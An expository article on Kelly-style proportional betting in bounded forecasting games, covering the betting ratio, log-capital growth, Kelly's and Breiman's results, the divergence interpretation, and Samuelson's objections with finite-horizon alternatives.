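# Proportional Betting in Bounded Forecasting Games: Choosing Each Bet to Maximise the Logarithm of Capital

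## The game, the bets and the arithmetic of capital

Proportional betting means staking a fraction of one's current capital, rather than a fixed sum, on each of a series of uncertain outcomes. A bettor who always stakes a tenth of her capital stakes more after a win and less after a loss. The bounded forecasting game is a simple mathematical setting for such bets. In each round, an investor chooses a stake, the market then announces an outcome whose size cannot exceed a known limit, and the investor's capital rises or falls accordingly. In this field, the investor usually tries to choose the fraction that makes the logarithm of capital grow as fast as possible. Adachi and Takemura (2010) point out in *Sequential optimizing investing strategy with neural networks* that a prediction of tomorrow's share price does not by itself determine how much to invest today.

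The game belongs to game-theoretic probability, which bases probability theory on betting. Shafer and Vovk (2001, *Introduction*) find the essential elements of this approach in a 1939 book by the French mathematician Jean Ville. A forecaster's claim can serve as an offer of bets because it implies a price. For example, if a website claims that 3 per cent of visitors click on an advertisement, anyone who doubts the figure can bet for or against clicks at the matching odds, and those bets are fair if the claim is true (adapted from Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026, *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*).

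### The protocol

The investor starts with a capital of 1, written $K_0 = 1$. Every round $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ then runs in the same order:

1. The investor announces a bet $M_n$, a positive or negative number or zero.
2. The market announces a move $x_n$, a number between −1 and 1.
3. The investor's capital becomes $K_n = K_{n-1} + M_n x_n$.

One can picture the bet as a number of tickets that cost nothing. If the market's move is 0.4, each ticket pays its holder 0.4, and if the move is −0.4, the holder owes 0.4 per ticket. An investor who expects a positive move takes a positive number of tickets, and one who expects a negative move takes a negative number, which amounts to selling them. The number can be fractional. "Forecasting" in the game's name refers to the ticket's price. Shafer and Vovk (2001) explain in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, a later chapter of the same book,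 that a price of zero expresses a forecast of zero for the move. In the fuller version that Miyabe and Takemura (2011) use in *Convergence of random series and the rate of convergence*, a third player, the forecaster, opens each round by naming a price $m_n$, and each ticket then pays $x_n - m_n$.

The protocol leaves out some constraints that real bettors face. Under the protocol, money is infinitely divisible and earns no interest, and the investor can buy and sell at the same price without commission. The bets also do not affect which moves are possible.

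Most papers in game-theoretic probability call the investor Skeptic and the market Reality, though Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, calls them Gambler and World. Skeptic is an imaginary scientist who bets imaginary money to test a theory, whereas an investor risks real money, but the rules are the same.

The market moves after seeing the investor's bet, so it is free to move against him. If he stakes a fifth of his capital on a positive move in every round, the market can answer −1 each time, leaving him with $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$ of his starting capital after six rounds. A market that always answers 0 leaves any investor's capital unchanged. So no betting rule can guarantee a profit, and a rule that has made money on past moves may not do so on the next one. Kumon and Takemura (2005), in *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers*,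 concede that it is "shaky" to bet more heavily on the side that past moves have favoured, since the market can reverse itself after seeing the bet.

If the market keeps choosing −1, the investor can profit by switching his bets to −1. To prevent such profits in the long run, the market has to keep its moves roughly in balance. Shafer and Vovk prove that the investor has a strategy that never risks debt and makes his capital grow without limit unless the average of the moves tends to 0.

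The protocol assigns no probabilities to moves. The moves need not be independent, have a stable average, or come from a random process at all. Shafer and Vovk allow the market to be a scheming opponent or simply the outcomes that occurred, with no strategy behind them. A betting guarantee proved for this game therefore applies to every sequence of moves, likely or unlikely. Probabilities can still enter through the investor's own beliefs, as in John Kelly's 1956 argument for the logarithm, but the calculation of capital does not depend on them.

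### The betting ratio and the ban on negative capital

A bet of 10 is reckless for someone who owns 11 and trivial for someone who owns 10,000. It is more informative to divide the bet by the capital that the investor holds just before placing it. The result is the betting ratio,

$$\alpha_n = \frac{M_n}{K_{n-1}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad K_n = K_{n-1}(1 + \alpha_n x_n).$$

An investor with 50 who bets 10 has a ratio of 0.2. If the move is −0.35, his capital shrinks by the factor $1 - 0.2 \times 0.35 = 0.93$, to 46.5. Applying the same step round after round gives capital as a product:

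$$K_N = (1 + \alpha_1 x_1)(1 + \alpha_2 x_2)\cdots(1 + \alpha_N x_N).$$

Setting the starting capital to 1 loses no generality, because an investor who starts with 500 and uses the same ratios ends with 500 times as much. A betting strategy is a rule that computes each ratio $\alpha_n$ from the moves $x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}$ that the investor has already seen. The simplest strategy uses the same ratio in every round. *Sequential optimizing strategy in multi-dimensional bounded forecasting games* (Kumon, Takemura and Takeuchi, 2009) calls this constant proportional betting.

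One restriction applies to every strategy: capital may never fall below 0. The investor has to respect it in advance, whatever the market might do, so it is no defence that a reckless bet happened to come off. The condition on a single bet follows from the factor $1 + \alpha_n x_n$. This factor changes linearly with the move, so its smallest value over all moves between −1 and 1 occurs at one of the two ends, and that value is $1 - |\alpha_n|$. It stays at or above 0 exactly when

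$$-1 \le \alpha_n \le 1.$$

These ratios make up the allowed range, which means the investor may not stake more than he has. The range depends on the limits on the outcomes. If moves could run only from −0.1 to 1, for example, a ratio as high as 10 would be safe.

The rules allow a betting ratio of −1 or 1, but either can bankrupt the investor. If he stakes all his capital on a positive move and the move is −1, he loses everything and, with nothing left to stake, can never recover. Adachi and Takemura therefore require a ratio strictly between −1 and 1.

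Without the ban on debt, the game would be too easy to be worth studying. An investor could bet 1 on a positive move and double the bet after each loss. If the market plays −1 three times and then +1, his capital goes from 1 to 0, −2, −6 and then 2. He comes out one unit ahead after any run of losses, provided that a win eventually arrives and somebody will lend him whatever he needs until then. The profit comes from the unlimited credit, so nothing about the moves can be inferred from it. Shafer and Vovk show that a limited credit line makes no substantive difference, because permission to borrow up to some amount $\beta$ has the same effect as a starting capital of $1 + \beta$. Frongillo observes that an investor in debt may never recover, since the market can respond to a negative balance by playing 0 in all later rounds.

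The ban also limits gains. Ratios and moves both lie between −1 and 1, so no factor can exceed 2 and capital can at most double in a round. Six rounds can turn 1 into at most 64, and only if the bettor stakes everything on the right side every time.

### Coin tossing and a six-round example

If the market may choose only +1 or −1, the game becomes coin tossing, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The investor bets on either side at even odds. No actual coin need be involved, and if there is one it need not be fair; the even odds are a feature of the bets. Coin tossing suits calculation by hand because a constant ratio $\alpha$ then produces only two factors, $1 + \alpha$ for each head and $1 - \alpha$ for each tail. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails,

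$$K_N = (1+\alpha)^h (1-\alpha)^t.$$

The table compares two investors over the six moves +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 (five heads and one tail). One keeps to a ratio of 0.2, and the other stakes everything on heads in every round.

| Round | Move | Bet at ratio 0.2 | Capital at ratio 0.2 | Capital at ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.200 | 1.200 | 2 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.240 | 1.440 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.288 | 1.152 | 0 |
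| 4 | +1 | 0.230 | 1.382 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.276 | 1.659 | 0 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.332 | 1.991 | 0 |

The cautious investor turns 1 into 1.99. The bold one is well ahead after two rounds, loses everything in round three, and gets no benefit from the three heads that follow. Had the single tail come first or last, both would have finished with the same amounts, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. (That holds for constant ratios only. An investor who changes the ratio as he goes along can do better or worse according to when the tail arrives.)

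A third investor, who bets a flat 0.2 in each round whatever his capital, ends with $1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.80$. He falls behind the proportional bettor because he doesn't raise his bets as his capital grows. His method also eventually breaks the ban on debt unless he stops in time. Five opening tails would leave him with nothing, and a sixth flat bet would put him at risk of debt. The proportional bettor at 0.2 would still hold about 0.33 after those five tails and could keep betting.

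A ratio of 0.5 on the same six moves gives $1.5^5 \times 0.5 \approx 3.80$, nearly twice as much as a ratio of 0.2. So betting less is not always better, even though the bold investor is ruined.

### Log capital

Long products are awkward to compare and to reason about. The logarithm turns them into sums:

$$\log K_N = \log(1+\alpha_1 x_1) + \log(1+\alpha_2 x_2) + \cdots + \log(1+\alpha_N x_N).$$

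All logarithms are natural. Log capital starts at 0, and each round adds a term that is positive after a win and negative after a loss. Doubling one's money adds 0.693 however much one had before. Losing everything takes log capital to minus infinity, and no later gain can make up for that. The difference in log capital between two investors determines the ratio of their capital, so an investor who is ahead by 0.693 has twice as much money as the other.

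At a ratio of 0.2, each head in the example adds $\log 1.2 = 0.182$ and the tail adds $\log 0.8 = -0.223$. The total is $5 \times 0.182 - 0.223 \approx 0.688$, which means the capital is multiplied by 1.99. The average over the six rounds is 0.115, equivalent to a steady gain of 12.2 per cent a round. The plain average of the investor's percentage gains and losses is higher, at 13.3 per cent, and compounding it would overstate the final capital.

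The gap arises because a loss lowers log capital more than an equal gain raises it. One head and one tail at a ratio of 0.2 multiply capital by $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, a loss of 4 per cent even though the percentage changes sum to zero. At a ratio of 0.5, the same pair multiplies it by 0.75. At a ratio of $\alpha$, the factor is $1 - \alpha^2$, so the loss grows with the square of the ratio.

Kumon and Takemura use an approximation for small constant ratios that separates the two effects. Write $s_N$ for the sum of the first $N$ moves and $V_N$ for the sum of their squares, the squared variation. Then

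$$\log K_N \approx \alpha s_N - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 V_N.$$

The first term is the gain from betting on the side that the moves favoured, and the second is the loss from their fluctuation. In the example $s_6 = 4$ and $V_6 = 6$, so a ratio of 0.2 gives $0.80 - 0.12 = 0.68$, close to the exact 0.688. At 0.5 the formula gives 1.25, while the true value is 1.33. At a ratio of 1 it gives a gain of 1.0, although the investor lost everything in round three.

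## Why the logarithm: Kelly's argument and the bet it prescribes

So far the logarithm has only made long products easier to handle. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, gave the investor a reason to maximise the logarithm of capital. His argument assumes that moves are drawn independently from a known probability distribution $Q$, an assumption the bounded forecasting game does not make. Given $Q$, the argument determines the size of every bet.

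### A gambler with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears results early. A wire brings him the winners of baseball games between two equally matched teams while he can still bet at even money. If the wire never errs, he stakes everything on each game and doubles his capital every time. Kelly then made the wire noisy, so that it names the true winner only with probability $p$, and asked how much the gambler should stake. (Kelly himself writes $q$ for this probability and $p$ for the chance of an error.)

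The gambler could choose each bet to maximise his expected capital. Betting a fraction $\alpha$ of his capital at even money multiplies it by $1+\alpha$ with probability $p$ and by $1-\alpha$ otherwise, so the expected factor is $1 + (2p-1)\alpha$. When $p$ exceeds one half, this factor rises with $\alpha$, so he maximises it by staking everything. Because the games are independent, staking everything each time also maximises his expected capital after $N$ games, which is then $(2p)^N$ times his starting capital.

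With $p = 0.6$ and 20 games, his expected capital is 38 times what he started with. But he has any money left only if he wins all 20 games, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. In that case he holds more than a million times his starting capital, and this one outcome accounts for the whole expectation. Kelly notes that a gambler who follows the rule indefinitely goes broke with probability one.

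### What the law of large numbers applies to

Suppose the gambler keeps to one ratio $\alpha$ instead. His log capital is then a sum of independent terms, one per game, all with the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, the average of many such terms settles at its expected value with probability one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\log K_N \;\to\; g(\alpha) = p\log(1+\alpha) + (1-p)\log(1-\alpha).$$

The limit $g(\alpha)$ is the growth rate, and over many rounds capital behaves roughly like $e^{N g(\alpha)}$. If two gamblers bet different constant ratios, the one with the higher growth rate therefore eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, with probability one. The table gives the figures for $p = 0.6$ and a starting capital of 1.

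| Betting ratio | Growth rate per round | Expected capital after 100 rounds | Median capital after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0150 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.0201 | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.0147 | 339 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.0024 | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.0340 | 13,781 | 0.033 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 83 million | 0 |

Expected capital rises with the betting ratio throughout the table, but median capital, which is the capital of a gambler with exactly 60 wins, peaks at a ratio of 0.2. Above a ratio of about 0.39, the growth rate is negative and capital shrinks towards zero, even though every bet is favourable.

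Thorp's *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1975) traces logarithmic utility, the idea that money's value to its owner grows as the logarithm of the amount, back to Daniel Bernoulli around 1730. Kelly instead uses the logarithm because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", which matters only when the gambler reinvests his winnings. He makes no claim about how much the gambler values money. For contrast, he describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This man's winnings add up, so the law of large numbers applies to the money itself, and he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return.

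Kelly also limits the claim to games that never end. He concedes that if play stops after $N$ bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. Later critics of the logarithm start from this point.

### The Kelly bet for any distribution of moves

The argument carries over to the bounded game with

$$g(\alpha) = E_Q[\log(1+\alpha x)],$$

where the expectation runs over moves $x$ drawn from $Q$. Lototsky and Pollok (2020), in *Kelly Criterion*, work out its first two derivatives:

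$$g'(\alpha) = E_Q\!\left[\frac{x}{1+\alpha x}\right], \qquad g''(\alpha) = -E_Q\!\left[\frac{x^2}{(1+\alpha x)^2}\right].$$

The second derivative is negative unless the move is always 0, so $g$ is concave, a hill with a single top. Its slope at $\alpha = 0$ is simply $E_Q[x]$. The investor should therefore bet on positive moves if their mean under $Q$ is positive, on negative moves if it is negative, and not at all if it is zero. When the top of the hill lies inside the allowed range, the slope there is zero, and the Kelly bet $\alpha^*$ solves

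$$E_Q\!\left[\frac{x}{1+\alpha^* x}\right] = 0.$$

This condition divides each gain or loss by the factor by which it multiplies capital. For a positive bet, the division shrinks gains and enlarges losses, and a larger bet strengthens both effects. The Kelly bet is the one at which the expected gains and losses are equal after this division. Most distributions give no closed formula for it, but the slope falls as $\alpha$ rises, so a computer can approximate the solution by raising $\alpha$ when the slope is positive and lowering it when the slope is negative.

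Sometimes $g$ is still increasing at the edge of the allowed range. That cannot happen at $\alpha = 1$ if $Q$ gives the move −1 any chance, because $g(1)$ is then minus infinity. But Lototsky and Pollok give an example in which the investor gains 0.5 or loses 0.1 per unit bet with equal probability, and $g$ peaks at a ratio of 4. If the rules let the market announce −1, a ratio of 4 breaks the ban on debt, however sure the investor is of his $Q$. The best ratio he is allowed is then 1, where a single −1, which his $Q$ treats as impossible, would ruin him.

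### Two outcomes and a ticket price

Suppose now that a ticket costs $\rho$ and pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The move is $1-\rho$ if it happens and $-\rho$ if it does not. An investor who believes the event has probability $p$ sets the slope to zero:

$$\frac{p(1-\rho)}{1+\alpha(1-\rho)} = \frac{(1-p)\rho}{1-\alpha\rho}.$$

Multiplying out, the terms in $\alpha$ on the two sides combine to $\alpha\rho(1-\rho)$, which leaves

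$$\alpha^* = \frac{p-\rho}{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

Kumon, Takemura and Takeuchi prove in *Capital process and optimality properties of a Bayesian Skeptic in coin-tossing games* that this ratio maximises expected log capital over any fixed number of rounds. In their version, $p$ may change from round to round, as long as it is the probability that $Q$ assigns to the event given the moves so far.

The ratio counts tickets per unit of capital. Each ticket costs $\rho$, so the share of capital that the investor spends on them is

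$$\rho\,\alpha^* = \frac{p-\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) use the formula in this second form in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. When $p$ is below $\rho$, the ratio is negative and the investor sells tickets, which is equivalent to spending a share $(\rho-p)/\rho$ of his capital on tickets for the opposite outcome.

An even-money coin has $\rho = 1/2$. With $p = 0.6$, the formula gives 0.4 tickets per unit of capital, which cost 0.2 of the capital. In coin tossing with moves of +1 and −1, each move is twice as large, so the same bet has the ratio $2p - 1 = 0.2$, which is the best row of the table.

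Suppose again that a website claims 3 per cent of its visitors click on an advertisement, and an investor believes the figure is 5 per cent. He should hold $0.02/(0.03 \times 0.97) \approx 0.69$ tickets per unit of capital, which costs 2.1 per cent of his capital. If the visitor clicks, his capital is multiplied by 1.67, and if not, he loses the 2.1 per cent.

### The growth rate as a divergence

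Those two factors follow a simple pattern. With the Kelly bet, the investor's capital is multiplied by

$$\frac{p}{\rho}\ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \frac{1-p}{1-\rho}\ \text{ if it does not,}$$

which is the probability he gave to the outcome divided by its price. If his $p$ is right, his growth rate is the expected logarithm of this factor:

$$g(\alpha^*) = p\log\frac{p}{\rho} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\rho} = D(p\,\|\,\rho).$$

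The expression on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $\rho$, a standard statistical measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when $p = \rho$ and positive otherwise. So the investor's best growth rate equals the divergence between his probability and the price. This rate is $0.6\log 1.2 + 0.4\log 0.8 \approx 0.0201$ per round for the coin and 0.0057 per visitor for the advertisement.

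Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) note in *Optimal Betting* that the number of rounds needed to reach a distant goal is close to the logarithm of the goal divided by the growth rate. A hundredfold gain therefore takes about 230 tosses of the coin, or 800 visitors to the website. By this estimate, the ratio with the highest growth rate also reaches the goal in the fewest rounds.

Kelly reached the divergence from the theory of communication. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, but only a theorem about suitably encoded messages gave that rate a practical meaning. Kelly wanted a meaning that held without any encoding, and found it in the gambler's growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, the best growth rate at even odds is

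$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is exactly Shannon's rate for the wire. A perfect wire carries one bit per game and lets the gambler double his capital each time. A wire that is right 60 per cent of the time carries 0.029 bits, the same quantity as 0.0201 in natural logarithms.

Kelly's treatment of races with many runners contains a result that at first seems to contradict the ticket formula. If the track takes no commission, he finds, the gambler should spread his whole capital over the runners in proportion to their probabilities and ignore the posted odds. For two outcomes that means spending $p$ on tickets for the event and $1-p$ on tickets against it. A pair of opposite tickets costs 1 and pays 1 whatever happens, so it is as good as cash. Once such pairs cancel, the gambler is left with

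$$\frac{p}{\rho} - \frac{1-p}{1-\rho} = \frac{p-\rho}{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

tickets per unit of capital, the same bet as before. A commission spoils the trick, since cancelling pairs then lose money, and the gambler has to hold back actual cash.

The link between growth and divergence also holds for moves of any size. Call a distribution $P$ of moves fair if its mean is 0, so that no bet has a positive expected gain under it. Multiplying each of $P$'s probabilities by $1+\alpha x$ gives another set of probabilities that sum to 1, say $R$, and from the definition of the divergence

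$$E_Q[\log(1+\alpha x)] = D(Q\,\|\,P) - D(Q\,\|\,R).$$

A divergence is never negative, so no constant betting ratio can make capital grow faster than $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, for any fair distribution $P$. An interior Kelly bet reaches this limit for the $P$ obtained by dividing $Q$'s probabilities by $1+\alpha^* x$. The condition that defines $\alpha^*$ guarantees that these new probabilities sum to 1 and have mean 0. The best growth rate is therefore the smallest divergence between $Q$ and any fair distribution.

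Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, study the case where the forecaster claims only that the true distribution belongs to some set. For well-behaved sets, such as all distributions on a bounded interval whose mean stays below a limit, the best growth rate is again the smallest divergence over the set. For other sets, the smallest divergence can exceed the best growth rate, and they construct a case in which it is positive although no bettor's capital can grow.

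### The small-edge approximation

In the approximation of log capital for small constant ratios, taking expectations turns $s_N$ and $V_N$ into the mean and the mean square of a move, and the growth rate becomes

$$g(\alpha) \approx \alpha\,E_Q[x] - \tfrac12\alpha^2E_Q[x^2].$$

This is largest at

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{E_Q[x]}{E_Q[x^2]}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad g(\alpha^*) \approx \frac{(E_Q[x])^2}{2E_Q[x^2]}.$$

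As a rule of thumb, the best fraction of capital to bet is the mean payoff per unit staked divided by the mean squared payoff. This is exact for an even-money coin, where the squared payoff is always 1. If the coin lands in the bettor's favour with probability $p = 0.5+\delta$, the fraction is $2\delta$ and capital grows at a rate of about $2\delta^2$ per round, so halving the edge cuts the growth rate to about a quarter. At $p = 0.51$, doubling the capital at that rate takes about 3,500 rounds.

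The approximation needs $\alpha x$ to be small for every move that can occur, and this can fail even when $p$ and $\rho$ are close. In the advertising example, they are only 0.02 apart, but a click raises capital by two thirds under the exact bet of 0.69 tickets per unit of capital. The approximation, mean over mean square, gives 0.42 tickets instead, which lowers the growth rate from 0.0057 to 0.0050.

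Here the approximation stakes too little, but it can also stake too much. Hsieh and Barmish (2017) show this in *On Kelly Betting* with a bet that gains 0.15 per unit staked with probability 0.95 and loses 0.95 with probability 0.05. The mean divided by the mean square is 1.43, which they cut to 1, the most their bettor may stake. The exact answer is 0.667. Staking that fraction of capital raises its logarithm by an average of 0.040 per round, while staking all of it lowers the logarithm by an average of 0.017, because the rare loss takes 95 per cent of capital. Since the exact problem is concave and standard software solves it quickly, they see little reason to approximate.

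### Breiman's long-run results

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet fixed proportions of their capital. He left open whether someone who adjusts his bets to past results could do better. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, settled this for games with finitely many outcomes whose rounds are independent repetitions, assuming that the bettor knows the probabilities and money is infinitely divisible. He calls a game favourable if some strategy makes capital grow without limit with probability one, and proves that such a strategy exists exactly when the best growth rate is positive.

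The comparison with other strategies rests on one calculation. Let $K^*_n$ be the capital of the Kelly bettor and $K_n$ that of a rival who may choose any ratio $\alpha$ after looking at the past. In a single round the ratio $K_n/K^*_n$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{1+\alpha x}{1+\alpha^*x} = 1 + (\alpha-\alpha^*)\frac{x}{1+\alpha^*x}.$$

At an interior Kelly bet the last fraction has expectation zero, so the expected factor is exactly 1, whatever the rival does. If both bettors start with equal capital, the expected value of $K_n/K^*_n$ therefore never exceeds 1. At any round fixed in advance, the chance that the rival is at least ten times as rich as the Kelly bettor is then at most one in ten. Breiman proves that, with probability one, $K_n/K^*_n$ tends to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1.

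He also determines when the rival falls behind without limit. In each round the rival's expected log gain, given the past, falls short of the best possible by some amount, perhaps zero. If these shortfalls add up to infinity and the rival never risks bankruptcy, $K^*_n/K_n$ goes to infinity with probability one. A gambler who always bets 0.1 of his capital on the coin with $p = 0.6$ falls short by 0.0051 every round, so after 1,000 rounds the Kelly bettor is typically about 160 times as rich. If the shortfalls have a finite sum, for instance because the rival switches to the Kelly bet after a while, his capital always stays above some positive fraction of the Kelly bettor's.

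Breiman compared the expected number of rounds that the Kelly bettor and a rival need to reach a goal. In a favourable game, as the goal grows, the rival's expected number of extra rounds tends to the sum of his expected shortfalls in log growth, divided by the best growth rate. With the $p = 0.6$ coin, a bettor who stakes 0.1 of his capital for 100 rounds and then switches to 0.2 needs about 25 extra rounds on average to reach any distant goal. The theorem requires that the Kelly bettor's possible log gains do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid, and this coin satisfies that condition.

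These results all concern the long run. For coin tossing, Breiman also considers a bettor who has exactly $n$ tosses and wants to maximise the chance of reaching a given sum. The best strategy for this differs from the Kelly bet and is the same for every $p$ above one half. As $n$ grows, the difference between the two strategies' chances of success shrinks to zero, uniformly over all goals. Breiman could not find the strategy that reaches a finite goal in the fewest tosses on average, and offers only a conjecture.

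Algoet and Cover later dropped the requirement of independence. They prove that, for outcomes with any joint distribution, maximising the expected log return of each round, given everything known so far, is optimal in the long run. The bettor still has to know the conditional distribution of the next outcome.

### Where the distribution comes from

In the bounded forecasting game the investor has to supply the distribution $Q$ himself, and the average of his log gains may have no expected value to converge to. Kumon and colleagues call the optimality of their formula "in a sense a trivial inherent optimality", since it holds for any $Q$, including one that puts all its probability on a single sequence of moves, so the hard part is choosing $Q$.

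A wrong choice is costly even when a true distribution exists. If the event really has probability $p$ and the investor bets as if it were $\hat p$, his growth rate is

$$D(p\,\|\,\rho) - D(p\,\|\,\hat p),$$

the market's distance from the truth minus his own. The same decomposition appears in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), which applies Kelly's model to biology. An investor who takes the 0.6 coin for a 0.7 coin bets 0.4 a round. He has picked the right side, but his estimate is slightly further from the truth than the even-money price is, and he slowly loses his money.

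One part of the argument survives without any probabilities on the market's side. Kumon and colleagues show that an investor who bets the Kelly ratio for his $Q$ ends with a capital of

$$K_N = \frac{Q(x_1,\ldots,x_N)}{\rho^{h}(1-\rho)^{t}}$$

after $h$ occurrences of the event and $t$ non-occurrences, on every sequence of moves. The numerator is the probability he gave to the sequence that occurred, and the denominator is the probability implied by the price. For the six tosses with five heads and one tail, a believer in $p = 0.6$ gets $0.6^5 \times 0.4 \times 2^6 \approx 1.99$, the capital that the constant ratio of 0.2 produced. A believer in 0.75 would have bet 0.5 and finished with 3.80. After the fact one can find the constant $p$ that would have paid best on the observed moves, and that calculation needs no $Q$.

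## Objections to the log objective, and betting less than it says

Kelly conceded that his argument covers only games that never end. Real investors stop at some point, and the economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that no stopping point is distant enough to make the logarithm right for everyone. He did not dispute Breiman's theorems. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) wrote that the log bettor will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". But he saw no reason to copy the log bettor, because the chance of finishing ahead doesn't measure how badly an investor may do when he finishes behind.

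### Tom, Dick and Harriet

Economists describe an investor's taste for risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible final capital, and assume that the investor maximises its expected value. In letters to William Ziemba, a finance professor who recommends Kelly betting, Samuelson compared three investors. Tom values a capital of $K$ at $\sqrt K$, Dick at $\log K$ and Harriet at $-1/K$. Harriet fears losses most, and would refuse any bet with an even chance of halving her capital, however large the possible gain.

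Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, works through the choices of three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, who can hold only cash and a stock that turns each dollar into either 4 dollars or 25 cents with equal probability. Tom puts all of his money into the stock, Dick half of his and Harriet two ninths of hers.

Playing more rounds does not make the three agree. Capital is a product of independent factors, so the expected value of $1/K_N$ is the product of $N$ identical one-round expectations. With two ninths in the stock, Harriet's capital is multiplied by 5/3 or 5/6 each round, and the expected reciprocal of that factor is 0.9. With Dick's half, the factors are 2.5 and 0.625, and the expected reciprocal is exactly 1. After 20 rounds, the expected value of $1/K$ is 0.12 with her own bet, which she finds as good as a guaranteed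 8.2 times her starting capital. With Dick's bet it is still 1, so she values his bet the same as holding cash, however many rounds she plays. The same holds for every Kelly bet inside the allowed range, because the condition $E_Q[x/(1+\alpha^*x)] = 0$ implies that $E_Q[1/(1+\alpha^*x)] = 1$.

Harriet's expected utility depends on long losing runs that almost never happen, because $1/K$ is enormous when they do. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, turn this into a general result (their Samuelson is Larry, not Paul). They consider utilities of the form $K^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, where a larger $\eta$ means more aversion to risk. Over a long horizon, such an investor makes the Kelly bet for a distorted distribution of moves, in which losses are more frequent than they really are if $\eta > 1$ and less frequent if $\eta < 1$. For an even-money coin the best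 ratio satisfies

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

Harriet has $\eta = 2$, so with the $p = 0.6$ coin she bets 0.101 of her capital, the Kelly bet for a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time. The $p = 0.6$ coin produces so few heads in fewer than one in a thousand runs of 1,000 tosses. Tom has $\eta = 1/2$ and bets 0.385, the Kelly bet for a coin that lands heads 69 per cent of the time, and his capital barely grows. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether an investor ought to care so much about such rare events.

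### What the defenders reply

Ziemba accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct. His defence, taken partly from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, concerns what "better in the long run" means. Markowitz finds it reasonable to say that the log bettor does better in the long run, because that bettor eventually gets ahead of any rival with a lower growth rate and stays ahead. He adds that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not act on this.

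Markowitz also traced the disagreement to what an investor's utility depends on. If it depends on final capital, the log bet may never come close to his best bet, however long the game. If it depends on the growth rate he achieves, the log bet becomes optimal as the game lengthens, because the achieved rate approaches its expected value and everyone who prefers a higher rate then prefers the same bet.

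*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends the logarithm without appealing to tastes. A person lives through one sequence of gambles, and when gains and losses multiply his wealth, its long-run growth rate per gamble equals the expected change in its logarithm. The paper also objects that people who can choose any utility function can excuse reckless behaviour. The first argument explains why the logarithm measures growth, but it gives Harriet no reason to value growth above safety. Evidence about how people actually choose doesn't give her one either. In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices were close to log utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth and close to linear utility when they were added to it.

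The Kelly bettor's advantage can also take a very long time to show. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, compares betting 0.02 of capital, the Kelly bet, with betting 0.01 on a coin with $p = 0.51$. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor's advantage is only half a standard deviation, or about a 69 per cent chance of being ahead. Raising that chance to 98 per cent takes 160,000 tosses.

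An investor who reinvests everything and has no deadline has good reason to maximise the logarithm of capital. One who needs the money on a certain date, or who shares Harriet's fear of loss, should bet less. Only someone with Tom's appetite for risk has a reason to bet more, and betting more slows the growth of his capital.

### A fixed number of rounds

Some investors know how many rounds they will play and how sure they want to be of the result. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, finds the constant fraction of capital to bet that maximises a chosen quantile of final capital, such as the median. For $n$ tosses of a favourable coin, the investor finds the largest number of heads $j$ that he will reach or exceed with at least the chosen probability. He then makes the Kelly bet for a coin that lands heads with probability $j/n$, as long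 as $j/n$ is above one half.

With three tosses at $p = 0.6$, the median number of heads is two, so the bet that maximises median capital is $2 \times \tfrac23 - 1 = \tfrac13$, larger than Kelly's 0.2. Long proves that the median-maximising bet converges to Kelly's as the number of tosses grows.

An investor who wants more certainty should bet less. In 100 tosses of the same coin, the probability of 54 or more heads is about 91 per cent. To maximise the amount he will have with 90 per cent probability, an investor should therefore bet 0.08 of his capital on each toss. At that level of confidence, he will have at least 1.38 times his starting capital, compared with 0.66 times if he bets 0.2.

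In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) fix the gambler's probability of success and find the highest growth rate he can achieve with that probability. Ignoring terms that matter little over many rounds, they find that he should bet as if the true probabilities were a blend of the real ones and those implied by the odds. For the coin, an equal blend on the logarithmic scale gives 0.101, which is Harriet's bet. They prove that this family of bets is the same as that of investors with constant relative risk aversion, such as Tom, Dick and Harriet. They present this as a resolution of the quarrel between Kelly's followers and Samuelson. The result lets an investor state his taste for risk as a probability of success, but he still has to choose that probability.

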